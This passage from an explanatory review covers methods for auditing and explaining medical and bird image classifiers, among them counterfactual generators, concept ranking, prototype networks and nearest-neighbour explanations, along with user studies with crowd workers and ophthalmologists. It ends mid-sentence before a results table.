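Auditors can also check counterfactuals by running other classifiers on them. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* tested three independent classifiers on tissue images altered to show more or less of a genetic abnormality in tumours. All three changed their scores in the intended direction, which suggests that the alterations resemble real signs of the abnormality. But if an auditor is looking for a shortcut that only one classifier uses, a correct finding will probably fail this test, because the other classifiers don't rely on that shortcut.

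*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* avoids generators on the grounds that they explain one black box with another. For a brain scan classified as healthy, its method finds the most similar scan classified as showing a tumour and identifies a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that classification. It then shifts the values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixels' values until the prediction changes. In tests on brain scans and skin lesions, the results stayed closer to the originals than those of generative methods. But the method doesn't require the results to look medically plausible, and a doctor may not be able to identify what a slightly brighter patch represents.

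### What the dermatologists found

To get those names, DeGrave and colleagues kept 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs for which all five classifiers' counterfactuals changed the prediction and looked clean. Two dermatologists viewed the images in pairs, without knowing which image was which or which classifier a pair came from. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they noticed. At first the dermatologists used their own words. The team then grouped their terms into a menu, to which the dermatologists could still add new ones.

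Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the 960 pairs would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics card. This is a lot of expert time and computing, but a university or a regulator could manage it.

For each classifier, the team counted how often the dermatologists noted a feature and whether it was stronger in the benign or the malignant version. These are some of the results:

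| Feature | Effect on the prediction | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma in DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| More visible grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not commonly |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign in DeepDerm, towards melanoma in Scanoma | Not commonly |
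| Darker surrounding skin in clinical photographs | Towards melanoma | Not commonly |

The effect in the last row is the most worrying. It was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. But the generators may have changed skin tone and lighting together, so the audit can't show which of them the classifiers respond to.

Pinkness was easier to test directly. The team used a formula, not a generator, to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, then reran the classifiers. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This test is the strongest evidence in the audit because anyone with the classifiers and the public images can repeat it.

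The test also shows that counts don't measure the size of an effect. The dermatologists noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shifts changed DeepDerm's scores the most, by up to 0.17. For most of the other features, no tool could change the feature alone, so the evidence for them comes only from the generated images. The method also can't reveal a pattern that dermatologists don't notice or can't describe.

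The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), reports the same mix of medically sensible and undesirable features.

### Ranking thousands of concepts

A large multimodal model, which accepts pictures and text and answers in words, can act as a skin classifier when asked whether a photographed lesion is benign or malignant. Its answers can depend oddly on the prompt. Earlier research found that GPT-4o did about equally well on light and dark skin when it received only the question, but that adding example cases improved its results on dark skin and worsened them on light skin.

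Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, looked for features that might explain this. Their method, VCR, needs gradients, which GPT-4o's owner doesn't provide, so they studied a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, that behaved similarly. VCR has four steps:

1. **Label the images.** CLIP scores how well each image matches each of thousands of concepts, drawn from common English words and dermatological terms. Nobody has to label images by hand.
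2. **Find each concept's direction.** The method records the audited model's activations *A* for the same images. For concept *k*, with CLIP scores *y*, it finds the *w* that minimises ‖*Aw* − *y*‖² + λ‖*w*‖², where λ discourages large values. Scaling *w* to length 1 gives the direction *v*ₖ.
3. **Measure sensitivity.** Let *S* be the log-probability of the answer "malignant", averaged over the pieces of the word. The concept's importance is the average over *N* images: ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σ ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ) · *v*ₖ.
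4. **Discard chance results.** The method repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps a concept only if ψₖ differs from 0 at a strict threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of concepts. For 20,000 concepts, that is 0.0000025.

Step 3 resembles TCAV but keeps the size of each effect. In the earlier ivy example, where the TCAV score was 0.75, VCR would average the four sensitivities and give 0.65.

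Janizek and colleagues tested VCR on models trained to treat a feature, such as a shape or colour, as evidence against a label, using test images in which the feature usually appeared with that label. VCR identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly in 92% of cases, compared with only 18% for the correlational method they tried. A method that only correlates concepts with labels or outputs can't separate a feature's effect on the model from its association with the label in the test images. In another test, VCR failed on position, such as whether an object was on the left or the right, which a heatmap shows well.

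### Purple marks and skin tone

For the skin images, the team ranked concepts separately for light and dark skin, each with and without example cases in the prompt. "Tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) or both raised the probability of "malignant" in every condition except light skin with examples. The images that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy, rather than tattoos or bleeding.

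This led to a testable prediction that ink should make "malignant" more likely in the same three conditions but not in the fourth. Janizek and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of plain light and dark skin, drew purple dots on them and ran the model again. The results matched the prediction.

This is good evidence that ink influences this model and that the influence depends on both skin tone and the prompt. It is weaker evidence about the difference in accuracy, because the team didn't show that ink causes it, and GPT-4o may rely on something else. A person also has to interpret the ranking, because a reader who took "tattoo" literally would have tested the wrong thing. Similarly, the concept "hair" turned out to mean photographs of scalps, on which another model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of malignancy.

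### Summarising heatmaps over a dataset

Heatmaps can also support claims about many images if the auditor summarises the heatmaps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, which shrinks each heatmap to a low resolution and groups similar ones. If one group consists of chest X-rays whose heatmaps are bright in the top-left corner, the auditor can check a few of those X-rays for a hospital tag there. The method finds recurring patterns, but a person has to decide which ones are shortcuts.

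Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate part of that decision by comparing three models. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs using X-rays in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without were men. A reference model learned the same task from balanced data, and a third learned to recognise the patient's sex.

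For each X-ray, the method divides the three heatmaps into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. It then removes the part of the audited model's ranking that the reference model's ranking predicts, and does the same for the sex model's ranking. The audited model may be using signs of sex where the two remainders agree. A cell's shortcut value is *z*₁ × *z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are its standardised remainders, and the method sets negative values to zero.

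If both models rank the breast shadow higher than expected, with remainders of 1.5 and 2, the cell's value is their product, 3. A cell that both models rank lower than expected, with remainders of −1.5 and −2, also gets 3. A bright cell can therefore mark a region that neither model relies on much, which few readers of a heatmap would guess.

The method sorts the maps into recurring patterns, eight in the main analysis. On the X-rays, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow or the area below the lungs, while matching maps of legitimate evidence highlighted the lungs. Achara and colleagues also ranked new images by the error rates of the patterns they matched, and the top 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor with time to inspect only some of the images could start with the top-ranked ones.

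The maps may not show what causes the errors. Covering the cells with the highest shortcut values narrowed the accuracy gap between patient groups on the X-rays but widened it on tissue slides. The auditor also needs the classifier's weights, labelled images and a suspected attribute to compare against.

### Auditing with output scores alone

Many companies let outsiders send images to a classifier but return only scores. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for descriptions of images that such a classifier scores highly. It starts with a vague prompt such as "a picture of a bird". An image generator makes an image from the prompt, the classifier scores the image, and two language-model agents use the score to rewrite the prompt.

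Since there are no gradients, the method turns the scores into verbal advice. It compares the latest score *s* with a running average of earlier ones and measures how far *s* falls short of a threshold τ:

trend = *s* − average of earlier scores

intensity = max(0, τ − *s*)

Suppose the average "waterbird" score is 0.40, the latest drawing scores 0.55 and τ is 0.9. The trend is +0.15 and the intensity is 0.35, so the advice is to keep the general idea but keep adjusting it. One agent suggests specific edits and the other applies them. The search runs for up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or a little over four hours per class on two powerful processors.

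To find shortcuts, UNBOX has another model describe the high-scoring drawings and counts the most common terms. On Waterbirds, the dataset whose backgrounds match the birds, the common terms included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used the terms to sort the training images and retrain the classifier. The retrained classifier was 88.6% accurate on its worst group, competitive with methods that start with more access. This suggests the terms captured the shortcut, although retraining requires access that an outside auditor wouldn't have.

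The image generator is also a weak point. It probably draws water around a waterbird regardless of the classifier, so "water" could be common in the descriptions even if the classifier didn't use it. An auditor could check by generating the same bird on land and comparing the classifier's scores. The paper doesn't test medical images, for which the generator would also have to draw convincing X-rays or lesions.

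### Explanations that make a biased model look acceptable

An auditor may also receive explanations that the company has chosen. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate but irrelevant information could make people accept an obviously unfair model. They used tabular data about law graduates, not images. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

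The 83 participants each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and three similar candidates, shown with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions.

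People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. That group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while both groups with more information rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

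The participants were crowd workers, and professional auditors might be harder to fool. No comparable experiment has shown the same effect with image classifiers, but a company could easily present hundreds of accurate heatmaps centred on the lesion that would not show whether the classifier also responds to pink skin.

### What EU law lets people demand

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets market surveillance authorities obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, as well as the source code if this material isn't enough to check that a system complies. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. The right covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

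Many of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. The EU's data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions made solely by automated means, but that right usually doesn't cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a classifier's help. None of these provisions entitles an independent researcher to a classifier's weights.

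## Crowd workers and eye doctors judging whether a prediction is right

An auditor can judge a classifier by its behaviour on thousands of images, but a birdwatcher or an eye doctor usually has to decide whether to believe a single prediction about a single image. Some researchers think that post hoc heatmaps are the wrong tool for this decision, and that developers should instead build classifiers that are interpretable by design. Crowd workers have tried three such classifiers on bird photographs, and ophthalmologists have used a version of one to screen for eye disease.

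### Why build the explanation into the model?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", by which she means explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the original. A perfect imitation would equal the original, so nobody would need the original. If the simpler model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

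Matching outputs wouldn't be enough either, because the imitation could compute them differently. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation based on race could match the model's predictions fairly well and still give a false explanation of them. In an interpretable-by-design model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so the two can't differ.

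The argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a simple formula to a complicated network, and weaker against narrower explanations. For example, the auditors who found that pinker skin lowered one classifier's melanoma scores learned something true about it without reproducing the whole network.

Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. A limited dataset often allows many different models of about equal accuracy, and she suspects that a large, varied set of them usually includes an interpretable one. Researchers can test this for images by building interpretable models and measuring their accuracy.

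### BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced, scores each small patch of an image separately. The class score is the average of the patch scores *s*ᵢ:

class score = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ

The patch scores also form the heatmap. If a patch scores 6 for "wren" and the image has 100 patches, that patch adds exactly 0.06 to the image's wren score, whatever the other patches show. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's top five labels included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

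The patches also showed that BagNet used a shortcut, recognising the tench, a large fish, partly by the fingers of the people holding it up for the camera. Because of its simple design, BagNet ignores how the parts of an object fit together. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. Rudin is one of its inventors. For a 224-pixel photograph, the feature extractor produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from a cell of a training image so that people can look at it. The calculation has three steps:

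1. **Measure the distance.** For each prototype, the network finds the cell with the smallest squared distance *d*² from it.
2. **Convert the distance to a similarity.** The similarity is log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity.
3. **Add up the evidence.** Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. The weights start at 1 for the class's own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes.

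Here is the wren score in an invented network with three prototypes and ε = 0.0001:

| Prototype | Smallest *d*² | Similarity | Weight for "wren" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren's tail | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Wren's eye stripe | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Dunnock's bill | 3.00 | 0.29 | −0.5 | −0.14 |

The total for "wren" is 4.51. For "dunnock", the bill counts fully and the two wren prototypes count against, which gives a total of about −2.0, so the network predicts "wren". A last round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this isn't a dunnock, so it may be a wren".

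Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each. It was more accurate than two of the six ordinary networks it was built on, and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the other four. But it had 2,000 prototypes in total, which is far too many for a person to read.

ProtoTree reduces that number by arranging the prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, the network measures the distance *d* between the fork's prototype and the nearest cell of the image. It sends a share exp(−*d*) of the weight reaching that fork down the "present" branch and the rest down the "absent" branch, so at a distance of 0.2, 82% goes to "present". The prediction is the average of the class probabilities at the ends of the branches, weighted by how much weight reached each end.

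*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, which used only about 200 prototypes to classify 200 bird species. After training, following only the most likely path through the tree, which typically has eight prototypes, gives almost the same predictions as using every path. ProtoTree's accuracy was 82.2%, against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, although ProtoTree had the advantage of a network already trained on plants and animals. One fork used a green leaf to separate gray catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs were mostly surrounded by sky or water. Someone reading the tree could spot that shortcut without being told to look for it.

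### What a built-in explanation can still get wrong

A ProtoPNet explanation shows the similarities and weights that the network used, but the boxes drawn on the photograph are not part of the calculation. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that in most of the networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, every cell of the grid depends on the whole image. The software enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. The ivy may therefore have contributed to the match even if the box surrounds only the wren's tail.

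Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this by changing only pixels outside the box. The changes could move the box and lower the prototype's similarity, by 75% in one illustration. BagNet doesn't have this problem, because pixels outside a patch can't affect that patch's score.

The network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's judgment. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, as might happen if those photographs came from a different source. ProtoPNet then matched compressed test photographs of these species strongly to their prototypes. The similarities fell sharply for uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The explanation showed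 one bird's head beside another, so a viewer could not tell from it that compression mattered.

Rudin's argument therefore holds for the arithmetic but not for how people interpret the pictures. Experiments are needed to show whether people can use them.

### HIVE: 950 crowd workers and four kinds of explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with Grad-CAM heatmaps of an ordinary network. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 people in total. Participants typically had heard of machine learning or knew the basics. Most studies used bird photographs, because few people can tell 200 species apart. The researchers also hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

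In pilot studies, the full prototype explanations overwhelmed participants, so Kim and colleagues left out ProtoPNet's scores and weights and showed only the matched regions. For ProtoTree, they showed the model's path up to the last two forks and asked participants to choose the branches there themselves.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the right one, so guessing would give 25%. These are the results for birds:

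| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species chosen, when the model was right | Right species chosen, when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because no group judged predictions without explanations. People might accept 60% of an AI's answers by default, with or without an explanation. But because the species names were hidden, a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging.

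The gap between the first two columns is more informative, because it shows whether the explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It was about 20 percentage points with ProtoPNet and 18 with BagNet, but only 5 with Grad-CAM and 3 with ProtoTree. These results favour two of the interpretable-by-design models, but the advantage may not be general, since on ImageNet photographs the gap was 16 points with Grad-CAM and less than 2 with BagNet.

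People did much better with Grad-CAM when they could compare four heatmaps of the same bird, but only if the model was right. Participants were also asked which species they thought the model had predicted, and their answers suggest that the heatmaps gave them some idea of the model's prediction but not of whether it was correct. When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6% of the time and the right species only 26.4% of the time, which is close to guessing.

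BagNet's result on the same question counts against the idea that a built-in explanation is enough. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants only had to pick the reddest of the four heatmaps. They did so 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps were exact, but those for the top four classes looked too similar for participants to tell reliably which was reddest.

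The main difficulty with the prototype models seems to have been that they judged similarity differently from people. Participants rated how alike each prototype and its matched region looked. ProtoTree's similarity scores were practically unrelated to these ratings (the correlation was 0.06), and ProtoPNet's had no statistically significant relationship with them either. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor results.

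People still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants would prefer it to the one they had used. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. ProtoPNet's accuracy loss of at most 3.5 points is well below all three. But the choice was hypothetical, and the explanations had often failed to help the participants.

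### Was HIVE fair to prototypes?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, think HIVE was a poor test of prototype models. They object that it covered only two such models and one dataset, and that people interpret the points of a rating scale differently. HIVE's rectangular boxes could include parts of the bird that the prototype hadn't matched. It also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, whereas the model weighs all of them together. It tested prototypes by whether people could pick the right species, although nothing suggested that participants knew the species.

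Davoodi and colleagues ran their own experiments with six prototype models and three datasets of birds, cars and animals. They outlined the matched area instead of drawing a box around it, and gave participants simple choices instead of rating scales. Participants found 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 89.6% of ProtoTree's acceptable as reasons for identifying the object. But when they saw a prototype beside the region it had matched, they judged the two similar only 40.4% of the time for ProtoPNet and 35.0% for ProtoTree. The highest rate among the six models was 43.0%.

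The objections to the boxes and rating scales are reasonable, but the mismatch in similarity persisted after Davoodi and colleagues changed both, so HIVE's design is unlikely to have caused it.

The objection about hidden scores is stronger. HIVE removed information that ProtoPNet uses, so it didn't test whether people could follow the complete calculation. In the last experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with a relative confidence and a number identifying its class. They guessed ProtoPNet's prediction correctly 96.0% of the time.

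That task was easy, though, because participants could ignore the pictures and pick the class number that appeared most often, with the highest confidence. The researchers also kept only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer. The result shows that people can follow the sum, but not that they can tell when it gives a wrong answer.

The complaint about unfamiliar species is the weakest, at least when the aim is to help laypeople, because someone who could already name the bird wouldn't need the classifier. Still, participants' unfamiliarity with the species means HIVE's results may not apply to experts, and Kim and colleagues themselves say an ideal test would involve people such as bird specialists.

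Newer prototype methods have improved on parts of the problem. For *DisParQ* (2026), three groups of 40 people saw a prototype and chose which of four regions in a new image the model had matched to it. The odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ as with PIP-Net, the older prototype model that people edited in the debugging experiment. People need to find the matching region to use a prototype, but finding it doesn't tell them whether the prediction is right. As in HIVE, users of *EPIC* (2025), a method that adds prototypes to trained networks, recognised correct predictions but had difficulty identifying wrong ones.

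*Tell me why* (2025), which presents another self-explaining classifier, notes that a test for clinical use would need protocols like HIVE's and measures that reflect how clinicians work. A 2025 study of eye doctors compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations, a comparison HIVE lacked.

### Six ophthalmologists and a sparse BagNet

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In its early stages, the only signs in a photograph of the back of the eye may be a few microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a sparse BagNet to detect the disease. It scores 33-pixel patches and averages them as BagNet does, but the quantity that training minimises has an extra term:

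loss = classification error + λ Σ |*A*ᵢ|

*A*ᵢ is the evidence from patch *i*. The second term penalises every patch whose evidence isn't zero, so the network learns to base its answer on a few patches. A larger λ gives a cleaner map but can reduce accuracy. With the chosen value, the network was 90.6% accurate, compared with 91.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Doctors saw the evidence as up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. On images in which three ophthalmologists had marked the lesions, 94% of the network's boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% of boxes drawn from Guided Backpropagation maps of the ResNet-50. This agreement with the ophthalmologists makes the boxes plausible. They are also faithful by design, because each marks a patch whose score went into the average.

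Six ophthalmologists, with a median of nine years' experience, then judged whether photographs showed any sign of the disease. They did this under three conditions: without AI, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with the boxes added to those. Each round had 60 photographs, with 20 of healthy eyes, 20 of mild disease and 20 of moderate disease. The researchers chose them so that the network was right on 15 of the 20 in each group.

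| | No AI | AI prediction | AI prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added 2.8 percentage points, or about ten more correct answers out of 360, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The network was right on 75% of these images by design, so doctors who copied its answers would have scored almost as well.

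For mild disease, doctors' accuracy was 73.3% with the AI's prediction and boxes and 61.7% with the prediction alone. This is the relevant comparison for judging whether the boxes help, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues emphasise that, for mild disease, accuracy was significantly higher than without AI only when doctors had the boxes. The boxes may well help, since they ought to be most useful for small lesions, but this study is too small to establish it.

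The evidence on speed is stronger. Doctors were about a quarter faster with boxes than with the prediction alone, a significant difference (*p* < 0.0001). The boxes give a doctor a few places to check first, when she would otherwise have to search the whole retina for something tiny. The methods section has nothing about varying the order of the three rounds, so practice might have contributed. But practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the doctors were no faster with the prediction alone than without AI.

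Neither form of help significantly changed the doctors' accuracy on images the network got wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the network's errors did no harm. But each round had only 15 such images, or 90 answers from the six doctors, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of overreliance. The statistical model also treated all the answers as independent, although each doctor gave 60 per round. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

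Three of the six readers had also co-written the paper and marked the lesions used to check the boxes. They didn't see the correct labels, but they knew the system and what the study was meant to show. Repeating the study with outside doctors would be more useful than using a larger sample of images.

An ophthalmologist can look inside a box and check whether it contains a microaneurysm, but a crowd worker who doesn't know the species can't tell whether a highlighted throat is the right one. The doctors' expertise may not be the whole reason for their better result, because the two experiments also used different displays and tasks. Djoumessi and colleagues expect worse explanations in advanced disease, where lesions can cover large parts of the retina and no longer fit inside a small patch.

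## Similar images shown as the explanation

Example-based explanations rely on people's ability to judge whether two photographs show the same kind of thing. Someone may be able to do this even if they can't recognise a microaneurysm or a wren's tail. The most common version shows nearest neighbours, the training images that the network represents most similarly to the input. Neighbours have helped people judge labels for everyday objects, but they can mislead people when the possible answers look alike, as with bird species and dog breeds.

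### How software finds the neighbours

The feature extractor turns each photograph into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. Software compares the new photograph's list with those of the training images. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*t*):

*D*(*x*, *t*) = 1 − *f*(*x*) · *f*(*t*) / (‖*f*(*x*)‖ ‖*f*(*t*)‖)

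Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers, and the walker's photograph of a wren gives (4, 3). The training set contains four photographs:

| Training photograph | Its numbers | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Difference in the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren A | (5, 3) | 1.0 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Wren B | (4, 1) | 2.0 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Wren C | (8, 6) | 5.0 | 0.000 | 4 |
| Dunnock | (4, 3.5) | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0 |

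Each measure picks a different wren as the most similar. The last column is the relevant one if the classifier head gives no weight to the second number. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) uses a method called COLE-HP as a baseline. COLE-HP multiplies each number by the weight the head gives it, so numbers with no weight don't affect the comparison. Without such a step, the neighbours may resemble the input in ways that had no effect on the prediction.

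Even well-chosen neighbours don't affect an ordinary network's decision. The head computes the class scores from the photograph's own numbers, so deleting every wren from the collection after training would not change the answer. The neighbours show which images have similar features in the network, but not why it classified the photograph as a wren. If all three neighbours have ivy in them, the walker can't tell whether the network matched the ivy or the bird. Influence rankings, which Adebayo and colleagues tested, are at least based on each training image's estimated effect on the prediction.

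Many displays also show neighbours only from the predicted class. The walker would never see the dunnock in such a display, even though it is the closest photograph in the example by Euclidean distance.

### Neighbours and heatmaps for everyday objects and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence score. Different groups also saw one of the following:

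- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score
- a map of the most eye-catching object, computed without the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class

Before each question, all participants saw a definition and three random training photographs of the predicted class. The experiment therefore tested whether similar images were more useful than random ones, not whether examples were more useful than no examples.

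The network had labelled a third of the images correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the network fail. These are the average shares of correct decisions:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
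| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the object map, but on dog images they did significantly worse than people given no explanation. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours were lorikeets, and their blue and orange plumage exposed the mistake. When it confused two similar dog breeds, the neighbours looked so much like the dog in the photograph that they seemed to confirm the wrong label.

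Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on unaltered photographs with a natural mix of right and wrong labels, where most are right. They compared this with the accuracy of the model alone, whose label was accepted if its confidence was at least 55% on ImageNet or 50% on dogs. On ImageNet, the model alone was right 80.8% of the time, and people with confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time. The best heatmap raised this to 88.8%, and neighbours also added about four points. On dogs, people with neighbours reached 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the model alone, and every other group did worse than the model.

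For dog images, showing neighbours went from being harmful to being the best explanation when the mix of images changed. This is probably because people shown neighbours or classifier heatmaps accepted more labels, which lowers accuracy when two thirds of the labels are wrong and raises it when most are right.

Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six shown neighbours were correct on 76.7% of their decisions, and the five shown Grad-CAM on 68.0%. This is weak evidence, because the groups were tiny and nobody did the task without an explanation. A rough test that treats all 330 answers as independent gives about an 8% probability of a gap this large arising by chance.

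The study also found only weak correlations, from −0.12 to 0.22, between people's accuracy when using heatmaps and three common measures of how well a heatmap locates the object. A heatmap that covers the object well is therefore not much more likely to help.

### Marking the parts that match

One remedy for the ivy problem is to mark which parts of the two images match and to let those matches determine the prediction. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that do this in three steps:

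1. **Shortlist.** The classifier finds the 50 training images with the smallest cosine distance from the input.
2. **Compare patches.** It divides each image into a grid of 49 patches and reorders the shortlist by the five most important matching pairs.
3. **Vote.** The most common class among the top 20 images becomes the prediction.

The explanation shows up to five of the images that voted for the prediction, with boxes around the matching patches. The two classifiers pair the patches differently. CHM-Corr uses a separate network trained to find corresponding points, such as two birds' beaks. EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, based on the cheapest way to turn one set of patches into another:

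distance = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ*f*ᵢⱼ

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between patch *i* of one image and patch *j* of the other, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that moves between them. The sum covers only the five pairs with the largest shares.

In one example, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which skips the second step, labelled an ibex as a parachute because the photograph had clouds and blue sky, like many parachute pictures. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and labelled it correctly. On a standard test of 200 bird species, ResNet-50 classified 85.8% of photographs correctly, the plain neighbour classifier 85.5%, EMD-Corr 85.0% and CHM-Corr 83.3%, so making the neighbours part of the decision lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

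The user study had 709 participants, about 60 for each explanation and dataset. Each judged 30 labels, drawn from a set in which half were wrong. These are the results for birds:

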